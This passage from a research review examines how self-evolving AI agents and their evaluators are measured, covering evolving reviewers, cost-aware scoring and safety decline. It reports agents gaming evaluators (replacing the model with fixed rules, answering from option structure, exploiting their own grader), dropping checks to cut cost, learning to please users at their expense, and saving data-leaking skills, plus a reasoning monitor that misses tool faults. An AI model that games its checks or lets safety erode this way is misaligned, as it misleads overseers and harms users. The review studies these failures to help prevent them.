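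The search runs in epochs. The evaluator stays fixed within each epoch, so all agents face the same standard. Between epochs, the system compares the current evaluator with challengers from the archive on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The next epoch uses the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy, or the current one if there is a tie.

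The cautious estimate is set so that, under a simple statistical model, the evaluator's true accuracy has a 95% probability of being higher. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets an estimate of about 0.53, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73. This makes it harder for a new evaluator to be selected after a few lucky judgements.

When a new evaluator takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. Otherwise, a writer that scored 90% with a lenient reviewer would still rank above a better writer that scored 50% with a strict one. In a control run that kept the old scores, new evaluators barely changed the ranking of agents. The system has to score some agents again after erasing their scores, so it makes each interval between possible replacements twice as long as the last, which keeps the number of repeated scores below twice the number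 of evaluations in the whole search.

An estimate of an evaluator's accuracy can still be wrong. Let *Q(e)* be evaluator *e*'s exact score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. The chosen evaluator then satisfies

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \max_e Q(e) - 2\eta \;\ge\; Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

The winner's estimate may be too high by η and the best evaluator's estimate too low by η, so the error counts twice. If η is 5 points, a replacement can be up to 10 points less accurate on the anchor than its predecessor. If every evaluator judges the complete anchor, η falls to zero and each replacement must raise the score. Even then, the bound covers only the anchor, not papers that differ from those in it.

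On DeepSWE, the system's coding agent solved 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks, against 75.0% for a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with fixed evaluators. That is a difference of only two tasks, from one search per method. The evolved reviewer probably contributed little to this result. The reviewers used before the search produced the winning coder accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. A much stricter reviewer, used later, accepted 21% of failing patches but only 35% of correct ones. The advantage may instead have come from improvements to code that the coder and reviewer share, or from chance.

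The gains for scientific papers are larger but harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers by the fixed-evaluator system's writer and 40.5% of those by the best Red Queen writer. Finding that writer took about five times as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator system used, but another Red Queen writer reached 38.8% with about as many tokens as that system. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but it does not explain the gain, because the acceptance rates without it average about 26% and 44%.

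The four reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are included. The writers got better at convincing several AI reviewers, but no human judged the papers, so this doesn't show that their research improved.

Iacob and colleagues tried to correct reviewers' known bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. After the Red Queen system replaces a reviewer, it collects the AI-written papers that reviewer accepted and rewards its successors for rejecting them. These rejections determine a quarter of a reviewer's score, and agreement with human decisions determines the rest.

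The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. It matched human decisions on 80% of held-out papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. The correction treats every AI-written paper in the collection as deserving rejection, so a reviewer would lose points for accepting a good one.

An agent that evolved alongside its evaluator is hard to judge, as a test on mathematical proofs shows. Three AI graders marked four provers' proofs of 20 Olympiad problems. For each of three provers, all the graders gave full marks to the same number of proofs. The fourth was the best Red Queen prover. The grader from its own system gave full marks to 12 of its proofs, while the other two graders gave them to 8 and 9. The prover may have learned to exploit its own grader's weaknesses. But that grader also agreed best with human marks on other proofs, so it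 may have recognised correct proofs that the other two missed. Settling this would require humans to check the disputed proofs.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) say in *who evaluates the evaluator*, a plain-language account, that ground truth must remain part of the criterion to keep the system from drifting. They acknowledge that this also limits the evaluator to what the reference data can measure. Extra objectives, such as the one for AI-written papers, can go beyond the data, but then the builders have to decide whether those objectives are right.

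### When no ground truth exists

When no correct answers are available, a system can score its own answers by how well they agree. In majority-vote training, a model answers the same question many times, and the training rewards every answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this pushes the probability of the most common answer towards 1. If that answer is wrong, training makes the model more likely to give it.

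The method can still work well for a while. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This happened because when the majority is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and correctly receive no reward. In small-scale training, one model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 12.9 to 40.2.

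Longer training tends to collapse. In one run in the same review, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward the model received kept rising. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats a growing gap between the majority-vote reward and the true reward as a sign of gaming, but measuring that gap requires correct answers, which unsupervised training doesn't have.

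*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that whether label errors share a pattern matters more than how many there are. When researchers flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, training still pushed the model in the right direction, because the errors cancelled out across questions. Flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed the training signal. In the five models measured, majority-vote errors were about as unrelated as random ones, while a learned reward model, which tends to favour the same kind of response everywhere, did measurably worse. This explains why self-generated labels can help at first. Training on true rewards still produced a better final model.

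For agents that act through software, evidence about the result can replace some of the missing answers. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent and its evaluator both evolve while they work on a single task. The evaluator uses tools to inspect what the agent produced. For a budget spreadsheet, its first version checked only labels and headings, while a later version read the cells needed to check the totals. The system adopts a new evaluator only if a fixed reviewing model prefers its report to the current evaluator's report on the same work in two comparisons, one with each report first.

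On 600 office automation tasks, a single attempt succeeded 22.3% of the time and the full method 37.0%. A system with access to the benchmark's scores during its search reached 42.6%. Choosing among six attempts with the initial evaluator gave 31.2%, so much of the gain came from making several attempts. Removing the inspections lowered the full method's success rate by 2.7 points, and keeping the evaluator fixed lowered it by 1.6, so collecting new evidence seems to have mattered somewhat more than rewriting the checks.

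The method rejected 89.3% of changes that made the agent's output worse, compared with 71.2% for an adapted Red Queen system without its reference answers. It still made mistakes, such as reading a file's timestamp as a business date and choosing a failing result. Lin and colleagues warn that the agent, evaluator and reviewer may all misread evidence in the same way. They tested only three rounds per task and reset the system after each, so shared errors had little time to build up.

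Another safeguard is to remove the reward for making the evaluator easier to satisfy. *DecoEvo* (2026) uses one set of instructions to guide an agent that answers questions and another to guide the writing of grading rubrics. Separate audits decide whether to accept changes to the rubric instructions. A rise in the answering agent's total score never counts in favour of a change, because an easier rubric would also raise that score. However, the same model performs every role, so this does not protect against blind spots they all share.

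People can often produce a few reliable examples even when they can't build a large benchmark. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for evolving a metric made of small detectors, each for one kind of fault. The metric must agree with ten reference examples, and the researchers check it against held-out examples. On programming, database queries and report writing, agents guided by this metric achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement they achieved when guided by ground truth or the best available rubric. Without the safeguards based on the reference examples, the metric collapsed into a detector that measured nothing useful.

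Even with those safeguards, the agents gamed the rubric for reports. A separate judge caught the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Ten examples can expose an evaluator that accepts everything, but each one changes the agreement rate by ten percentage points, so ten are too few to tell whether a new evaluator is slightly better than the old one.

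## Success rate and execution cost

An evaluator can grade every answer correctly and still leave out execution cost. If the utility counts only successes, it does not penalise retries, longer reasoning or larger contexts. The acceptance rule then keeps any change that solves a few more tasks, however much it raises execution cost.

Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time and can always tell when it has failed. A modification lets it try each task up to five times. If the attempts are independent, its success rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and it makes 2.8 attempts per task on average. The score nearly triples because the agent makes more attempts, but the agent is no more skilled and still needs an average of 3.3 attempts for each task it solves.

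Retries raise the success rate less when the agent can't tell which attempt worked. *EvoMAS* (2026), which describes a method for evolving teams of agents, includes a test of this on SWE-bench Verified. When a single coding agent made ten attempts and a judging model picked the best, token use rose from 2.3 million to 40 million, but the success rate rose only from 33.6% to 37.8%. The evolved teams still beat such baselines at equal budgets, by 7.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a search can also find improvements that using more tokens doesn't provide.

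Telling an optimiser to limit running costs may not stop them from rising. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) had coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex improve a separate agent that ran on a smaller model, with instructions to keep any increase in cost per run minimal. On three of five benchmarks the improved agent still cost more to run than the original, because the optimisers had added steps such as retries after a failed spreadsheet edit and extra model calls for questions about documents. The extra cost may have been worthwhile, since the success rate on spreadsheets rose from 28% to 69%. By contrast, one of the sixteen agents tested by Wang and colleagues became more reliable while its cost per trial fell by 17%. The success rate alone doesn't show whether an improvement raised or lowered the cost.

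A success rate can also hide waste. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25. The agent spent the other $975 or so checking, over ten days, whether Apple had finished its review. An agent that checked once a day would have earned the same score.

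### Leaderboards that report cost

Kapoor and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent evaluations must control for cost. They ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and plotted accuracy against the price of the model calls. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other.

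Users can also split their tasks between two agents. If one agent solves 60% of tasks at $0.10 each and another solves 80% at $0.50, sending a random half of the tasks to each solves about 70% at an average of $0.30. A third agent that costs $0.30 per task is therefore worth using only if it solves more than 70%. This is why Kapoor and colleagues drew the frontier with straight lines between agents and left out any agent below the lines.

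The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) puts this into practice. For each combination of model and harness, it lists accuracy, cost and whether the agent is on the frontier. It uses each combination's most accurate run, which favours combinations with several runs because of the winner's curse. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 lacks comparable detail on what each run cost.

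Published costs also need checking. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recomputed the costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from its token logs. The typical published figure was accurate, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because cached tokens had been counted twice. Runs with OpenAI's o3 looked five times as expensive as they would at later prices. Builders of a self-evolving system therefore need to use one price list for the whole search. Otherwise, a price cut partway through will look like an improvement in the agent.

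Srinivasan and Menzies also tested whether more expensive agents performed better. Across seven benchmarks, they compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the difference in accuracy could have been chance. On 48 SWE-bench tasks, the top agent cost $170.78 in total and a rival cost $34.16. The rival's success rate was 14.6 points lower, but this gap was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether the agent that cost five times as much performs better.

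Agents usually failed the 20 hardest SWE-bench tasks, which cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. An agent that gives up early on hard tasks can therefore save a lot of money and lose few points.

### SEA-Eval and "pseudo-evolution"

An agent that learns from experience should need less effort when it repeats a task. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on this idea. Its 32 tasks (12 easy, 18 normal and 2 hard) involve either browsing the web or working with files and programs on a computer. Each task has one or two slots, such as a file name or a search term, that the researchers can change without affecting the method or the difficulty.

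The benchmark arranges these tasks into 92 sequences, and the agent keeps its memory from one task to the next. In a "correlated" sequence, it does the same task three times (R1, R2 and R3) and then two versions with different details (A2 and A3). Other sequences insert three unrelated tasks before the agent returns to the original task or a variant of it. In a "noisy" condition, the agent starts with twenty irrelevant skills in its memory, which tests whether they keep it from finding what it needs.

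Jiang and colleagues record the success rate and the number of tokens *T*. Their efficiency slope is

$$K_{\text{eff}}^{(k)} = \frac{T_{k+1} - T_k}{\Delta N}$$

where $\Delta N$ is 1 for neighbouring steps in a sequence. If an agent uses 200,000 tokens on one run and 80,000 on the next, the slope is −120,000. They interpret slopes that start negative and approach zero as a sign that the agent is replacing fresh reasoning with stored experience. If the slopes are flat or erratic and the success rate doesn't improve either, they call the result pseudo-evolution. The agent completes its tasks but works each one out from scratch, so its total cost grows in proportion to the number of tasks. This can happen because it stores nothing of general use, or because it fails to retrieve what it has stored.

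The table shows results for correlated sequences of easy tasks. Token counts are means, in thousands, and the success rate covers all five stages.

| Agent | R1 | R2 | R3 | A2 | A3 | Success rate | Change from R1 to R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 198.7 | 78.8 | 63.6 | 96.0 | 139.8 | 95.0% | −68% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905.1 | 1,058.5 | 1,118.7 | 868.7 | 897.5 | 96.7% | −41% |
| Hermes | 355.9 | 271.4 | 226.7 | 234.1 | 298.6 | 65.0% | −36% |
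| Claude Code | 252.0 | 94.2 | 99.7 | 171.5 | 104.8 | 91.7% | −60% |
| Codex | 128.7 | 116.2 | 115.3 | 107.2 | 157.8 | 85.0% | −10% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded about equally often, but OpenClaw used far more tokens, up to 31.2 times as many on a single task. A benchmark that reported only success rates would not have shown this difference. Jiang and colleagues go further and conclude that GenericAgent truly evolves, while OpenClaw shows the hallmarks of pseudo-evolution.

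### Whether falling token use shows learning

The table supports the finding about waste much better than the conclusion about learning. Codex's token use changed least over the three repetitions, but it also started as the lowest of the five. If a task needs about 100,000 tokens however well the agent knows it, an agent that starts at 129,000 can save little. The slope measures change, so it favours agents that begin wastefully. Over all five stages, GenericAgent used only 8% fewer tokens than Codex.

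Jiang and colleagues write that OpenClaw's token use barely decreased over repeated runs, but the mean in their table falls by 41%. Large drops on a few token-heavy tasks can lower the mean this way, so the typical task may have changed less. The researchers also suspect that OpenClaw memorised shortcuts. They reason that a system that did this would need more tokens again when the details of the task changed, but OpenClaw used fewer tokens on both new versions than on the third repetition.

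GenericAgent's token use instead rose from 63,600 on the third repetition to 139,800 on the last new version. This reversed more than half of the earlier reduction, though use was still 30% below the first run. Part of GenericAgent's improvement therefore seems specific to the exact task it had repeated. The new versions may also have been slightly harder or easier by chance. Running each version with an empty memory would show whether they were, but the table doesn't include such runs.

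The agents also ran under different conditions. Four used Claude Opus 4.6, while Codex used GPT-5.5. Hermes, Claude Code and Codex had a limit of fifteen minutes per task, which lowers the success rate and can also lower token use, because an agent that runs out of time stops using tokens. The table gives only one success rate per agent, so it doesn't show whether success stayed the same as token use fell.

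Token counts are also an imperfect measure of monetary cost. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 prices per million tokens of $2.50 for new input, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output. Suppose two agents each read 80,000 new tokens and write 20,000, but one also resends 900,000 cached tokens. That agent uses ten times as many tokens as the other but costs $0.73 instead of $0.50. Jiang and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's high token use mainly to resending uncompressed context, so the gap in cost could be much smaller than the gap in tokens.

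Eight of the benchmark's twelve authors also wrote *GenericAgent* (2026), the paper that introduced the best-performing agent. The paper comes from a joint laboratory of Fudan University and Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology. The agent is designed mainly to keep its context under 30,000 tokens, so a benchmark that ranks agents by token use measures what the agent's designers set out to improve. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but an independent team should repeat them before anyone relies on the ranking.

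Even with perfect measurements, falling token use could mean that the agent has learned a general method, saved a script for one exact task, or begun to skip its checks. Rising use can be a good sign, for instance if the agent has learned to test its work before submitting it.

### How an agent can game the cost

The obvious remedy is to subtract cost from the score:

$$U = \text{success} - \lambda \times \text{cost}$$

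The number λ is the exchange rate between execution cost and success rate. When λ is 0.2 per dollar, spending another dollar per task is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by at least 20 percentage points.

Suppose a coding agent costs $1.00 per task, of which $0.30 goes to reviewing each patch before submitting it. The review fixes some faults that the benchmark's tests would catch and others that they would miss. A candidate version of the agent drops the review.

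| | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 80% | 76% |
| Patches that are really correct | 80% | 66% |
| Cost per task | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| Utility based on the tests | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Utility based on real correctness | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The acceptance rule adopts the candidate because its measured utility is higher, although one patch in ten now passes the tests with a hidden fault. The rule drops a step if λ times the money saved exceeds the measured loss of success, which happens here when λ is above 0.13 per dollar. If the tests caught every fault, λ would have to exceed 0.47 per dollar. When λ is between these values, the rule drops a step that the builders would keep if they could see the real quality.

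Subtracting execution cost from the score makes this kind of error more likely, because builders can count tokens almost exactly, but their tests usually measure only part of what a careful step achieves.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a utility of this kind in a real system. With *p* as the benchmark score, *c* as the cost in dollars and *t* as the time in seconds, it was

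$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\,\Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\big)\Big) + 0.25\,\Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\big)\Big)$$

and a run that exceeded 300 seconds lost half its utility. Saving one dollar is worth as much as five points of score, and saving one minute is worth ten points. A change that skipped a minute of testing and lost nine points would therefore count as progress. An agent that gave up on every task at once, for free, would get 0.50, not far below the roughly 0.59 that the initial agent's average results imply.

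Over fifteen iterations, the agent's success rate on fifty SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 51%, and its average cost per problem across all the benchmarks fell from $1.91 to $1.70. The agent could still make large real improvements, such as a better editing tool, and these outweighed anything it could gain by cutting corners. Cutting corners would offer a greater relative gain to a mature agent whose remaining improvements are small.

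A system's score and cost can both improve without the kind of learning its builders want. Tsui and colleagues saw this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Almost every optimiser that worked without extra guidance replaced the language model with a program that chose each action by fixed rules. Success on held-out games rose from 58% to nearly 100%, and the running cost fell to almost nothing. This would be a perfect result by the standard of *SEA-Eval*, and it would suit a user who only wanted to play ALFWorld, but the program is useless for anything else.

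On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about theorems, most runs found a way to answer some questions from the structure of the answer options alone, without calling the model. Accuracy rose from 26% to 65%, and the running cost fell by about a third. This games the evaluator, and a utility that included cost would have rewarded both the higher accuracy and the lower cost.

### A price, a cap or a frontier

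The three main ways to combine success and cost are to fix λ, to limit one quantity and optimise the other, and to keep the whole frontier and choose later. The table applies three values of λ to four imaginary agents.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per task | Utility, λ = 1 | Utility, λ = 0.1 | Utility, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $0.10 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.599 |
| B | 65% | $0.30 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.647 |
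| C | 80% | $0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.795 |
| D | 82% | $1.50 | −0.68 | 0.67 | 0.805 |

A fixed λ makes the trade-off explicit and gives the search a single number to raise. If a solved task is worth *v* dollars to the user and a failure does no harm, λ should be 1/*v*. Agent A is the best choice when a solved task is worth $1, C when it is worth $10 and D when it is worth $100. But few builders know *v*, which differs between users, and a wrong answer that looks right can do more damage than an obvious failure.

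A cap on cost is easier to set, because most organisations have a budget. With a cap of $0.40 per task, B is the best single agent, although no value of λ would select it. Sending three quarters of the tasks to C and the rest to A would also cost $0.40 on average and would solve 75%. Spending below the cap doesn't affect an agent's score, so the search doesn't select against useless retries until they push the cost over the cap. A cap on each task mostly cuts off the hard ones, while a cap on the average lets an agent spend more on retrying easy tasks by abandoning hard ones early.

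The reverse arrangement, minimising cost while keeping quality above a floor, can fail badly if builders check the floor only on the tasks used in the search. Qian and colleagues adapted an existing optimiser, Meta-Harness, to work this way on GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated apps and services. They allowed quality to fall by at most ten points during the search. On held-out tasks it fell by more than sixteen, from 56.2% to 39.8%, for a saving of $0.16 per task. The held-out tasks came from different simulated worlds, so the excess drop may reflect poor transfer as well as luck. In either case, builders need to check the floor on held-out tasks and leave a margin for error.

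Keeping a frontier avoids deciding how much extra cost a higher success rate justifies before anyone knows what is achievable. All four agents in the table are on the frontier, so someone still has to choose between them. The frontier can also contain useless agents, such as one that does nothing and costs nothing, which stays on it unless another free agent solves a task. Measurement errors add agents whose score or cost looked good only by luck.

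The frontier is mainly useful during the search. An agent can have a low cost because it often stops too early, and a modification that fixes this will raise its cost. A rule that accepts only lower-cost agents would reject the fix, along with every later improvement that would have built on it. Qian and colleagues therefore let a candidate advance to fuller testing if it probably improves either quality or cost. They set no limit on cost increases but allow quality to fall by at most ten points. They apply the users' preference only at the end.

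On GAIA2, the agent with the highest development quality under this method solved 62.9% of held-out tasks at $0.45 each. The starting agent solved 56.2% at $0.78, and a search for quality alone reached 57.3% at $0.61, so considering cost evidently doesn't have to reduce quality. But when Qian and colleagues required every candidate on ClawMark, a set of office tasks, to be cheaper than its parent, only 3 candidates advanced instead of 11, and the final agent was worse. The margins of error they report cover repeated tests of the final agents, not repeated searches, so a second search could turn out differently.

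### Spreading the cost of the search

The search costs money too, which a comparison of running costs leaves out. If the search costs *S* and users then run the agent *N* times at a cost of *c* each, the full cost per use is *c* + *S*/*N*. Suppose the new agent solves a fraction Δ*p* more tasks than the old one, costs Δ*c* more per task, and earns *v* dollars for each solved task. The search pays for itself if

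$$N > \frac{S}{v\,\Delta p - \Delta c}$$

provided the denominator is positive. If it isn't, every use adds to the loss.

The search by Robeyns and colleagues cost about $7,000. At a saving of $0.21 per problem, recovering that cost would take more than 33,000 problems. If each solved task is also worth $5 and the 34-point gain in success rate is real, it would take about 3,700. But the gain was measured on the same fifty tasks that guided the search, so it may be smaller on new tasks. If only half of the gain holds there, recovering the cost would take about 6,600 problems.

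El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compared automatically designed agents with human-designed ones. The automatically designed agents had a lower total cost of design and use on only two datasets, and only after more than 15,000 uses. On the other datasets, their gains did not justify the cost of automatic design at any scale.

Newer searches can be much cheaper. Tsui and colleagues gave their optimisers budgets of $5, $10 or $25. A $10 search on the spreadsheet tasks cost about as much as running the finished agent on 580 spreadsheets. The $25 searches scored only three points higher on average than the $5 ones. Searches that rewrite a whole harness are still larger. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median of 26 million tokens for one such search and about 43 million on Terminal-Bench, where testing each resulting agent took another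 424 runs.

Builders can reduce testing costs by spending little on weak candidates. Successive halving gives all candidates a similar small budget, drops the worse half, and gives the rest more. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this method on their 34 SWE-bench runs. It cost $354, compared with $5,400 to test everything, and in about 80% of cases it chose an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one. However, the replay supplied the method with the cost of each run in advance, which isn't possible in a real search, and the method's lead over others shrank without that information.

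The search cost should influence whether to start a search and whether to continue it. Once spent, it should not affect which agent to release, because it is the same for every candidate from that search. The number of uses *N* should include only the tasks that the agent will realistically handle before a new model or a change in the work makes the improvement obsolete.

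## What the score leaves out: safety and the capacity to improve further

Self-modification can also change an agent's safety and its capacity to produce better successors, both of which are much harder to measure than execution cost. Safety here means that the agent refuses harmful requests and does no harm while carrying out ordinary ones. An acceptance rule based only on the success rate can allow changes that damage either property.

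### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-evolution "misevolution" when it has harmful results that nobody intended. They looked for it in agents that retrained their model, stored memories, built or adopted tools, or changed their workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

Retraining made the tested models less safe. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Over 200 training steps, two models trained this way gave fewer and fewer safe answers to harmful requests, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A computer-use agent that trained on tasks built around its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites.

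Memory can have a similar effect even when the weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down useful strategies. They then put these strategies in its prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. They sent the same requests to a different agent before and after a search for better workflows, which used only ordinary programming problems. The last column shows the effect of adding an instruction, either to treat memories as references only or to consider safety when choosing an answer.

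| | Before | After self-evolution | With an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each request and picked one, tending to pick detailed answers. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow picked a refusal only when all three attempts refused, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests. That is close to the observed 5.6%, although attempts by one model at the same request are rarely independent.

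Memories can also teach an agent to please users at their expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which actions that had earned good feedback in the past were wrong for the next request. In one case, a medical agent offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. The models acted against the interests of users or their employers in 71.8% of these cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories, this rate doesn't show how often agents would collect such misleading ones. In a simulation, a customer-service agent that gathered its own experience behaved stably for about fifty rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to hand out refunds.

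The evidence on tools is weaker. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where it might be dangerous, such as on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but the test did not compare them with agents that had not built a tool beforehand. In a separate test, agents were offered outside code with hidden malicious parts, and even the most careful model refused only 7.3% of it. Instructing that model to check for safety raised its refusal rate to 69%, so much of the problem was that it had not checked the code.

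### Tests with a comparison agent

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-evolving personal assistants with copies that could not change. The assistants handled a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. After a series of ordinary tasks with feedback, both versions faced new tasks that they could complete without breaking any safety rule. The evolving assistants completed 47.2% of these tasks and the copies 35.7%. However, the evolving assistants also had 316 safety failures in 720 tests, while the copies had none.

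The zero is largely a product of the method, because a search had rewritten the tests to find cases where the evolving agent failed and its copy did not. Across every version of the tests that the search tried, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). The evolving agent alone failed 514 times, and the copy alone failed 242 times. The gap of eight percentage points is a fairer estimate than 44, though it too comes from tests designed to provoke failures.

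The saved changes show how the failures arose. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked. Others saved a rule beginning with "always" after one task, and the rule later took priority over general safety instructions. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones, but it caught only 54.8% of the failures that came from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

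Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures as reusable "skills". For example, a user might ask for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address whenever someone saves code, and ask the agent to store it as the team's standard. A later user who asks only for "the standard scripts" then gets the leaking script too. Mao and colleagues gave each agent nine malicious and nine harmless tasks to learn from, cleared everything except its skills, and then set three more harmless tasks. They did this 25 times for each of 21 combinations of agent and evolution method. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, and in 15 they went on to do harm in the final harmless tasks. Compared with agents that did not evolve, evolving agents did better on the harmless learning tasks in 15 combinations and did more harm on the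 malicious tasks in 17.

When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, which suggests that ordinary experience does little damage. Another of their experiments fits this poorly. In that experiment, two combinations did harm in 16.0% of final tasks with no malicious tasks beforehand, and in 35.3% after three.

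*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that harmless experience is enough to make agents less safe. The success rate of attacks on agents in simulated homes and on websites rose early and stayed high, although the agents' memories came only from harmless tasks. The two papers probably measure different things. Mao and colleagues counted harm done during harmless requests, while attack success usually means carrying out harmful requests. Practice on ordinary tasks may make an agent more willing to obey a harmful request without making it do harm unprompted. Shao and colleagues' malicious-code results fit this explanation.

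### Safety lost by neglect and safety lost to the score

Safety can decline because nothing selects for it, or because unsafe versions score higher. The difference matters for how a longer search behaves. Suppose proposed changes lower safety by *d* points on average, with a standard deviation of σ, and that score and safety changes are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If the system adopts the highest scorer of *K* candidates, the expected change in safety is

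$$-d + \rho\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is again the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. Let *d* be 0.5 and σ be 3. If ρ is 0, safety falls by 5 points over ten adopted changes, whether the system tries 8 candidates per round or 80. This is neglect. If ρ is −0.3, safety falls by about 18 points with 8 candidates and 27 with 80, because selection now works against safety. Builders could tell the two apart by comparing the safety of top scorers with that of average candidates from the same round.

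A coding benchmark without harmful requests gives no credit for refusing them, so the ability to refuse can decline by neglect. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow in current models, which would make *d* positive. The refund agent is a case of conflict, because giving money away raised its rating. An assistant that skips a confirmation step to finish more tasks is another.

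An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that both occur. They compared several protections on the agent OpenClaw, testing each on 150 final tasks. "Usefulness only" edits and removes skills without information about safety. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security add-ons. SafeEvolve, their own method, checks skills for unsafe steps when the agent writes or reuses them, and SafeEvolve-UP does more to keep useful steps.

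| Protection | Harm in final tasks | Success in final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |

Better housekeeping alone removed more than half of the harm and raised the success rate, so many of the unsafe skills were not needed for success. Reducing harm further, from 8% to about 4% or 5%, came with a lower success rate, which suggests that some skills mixed useful and harmful steps. The three lowest harm rates correspond to 6, 7 and 8 tasks out of 150, which are too close to rank. Among those three, SecureClaw had the highest success rate, so the results give little reason to prefer SafeEvolve to it.

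### The capacity to produce better successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on finished searches. It examined how well the measure each system uses to choose parents correlated with the best score an agent's descendants later achieved. The table gives the correlations, weighted towards agents with more test results.

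| What predicts the best descendant | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own performance, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Own performance, Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Pooled results of the family, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.29 means an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The correlation may be low partly because of noise, since a score from a few tasks is a poor measure even of the agent's current skill. Older agents also have more descendants, and the best of many tends to score higher than the best of a few. Without the weighting, the pooled results lead by less on SWE-bench Verified (0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44) and by more on Polyglot. The evidence that an agent's own score is a weak predictor of its best descendant's score is therefore stronger than the evidence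 for any particular size of the pooled results' advantage.

The pooled measure estimates what Wang and colleagues call clade metaproductivity. In biology, a clade is an ancestor with all its descendants. The true metaproductivity of an agent is the expected utility of the agent that the search would finally select from its clade. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by the success rate pooled over the clade so far:

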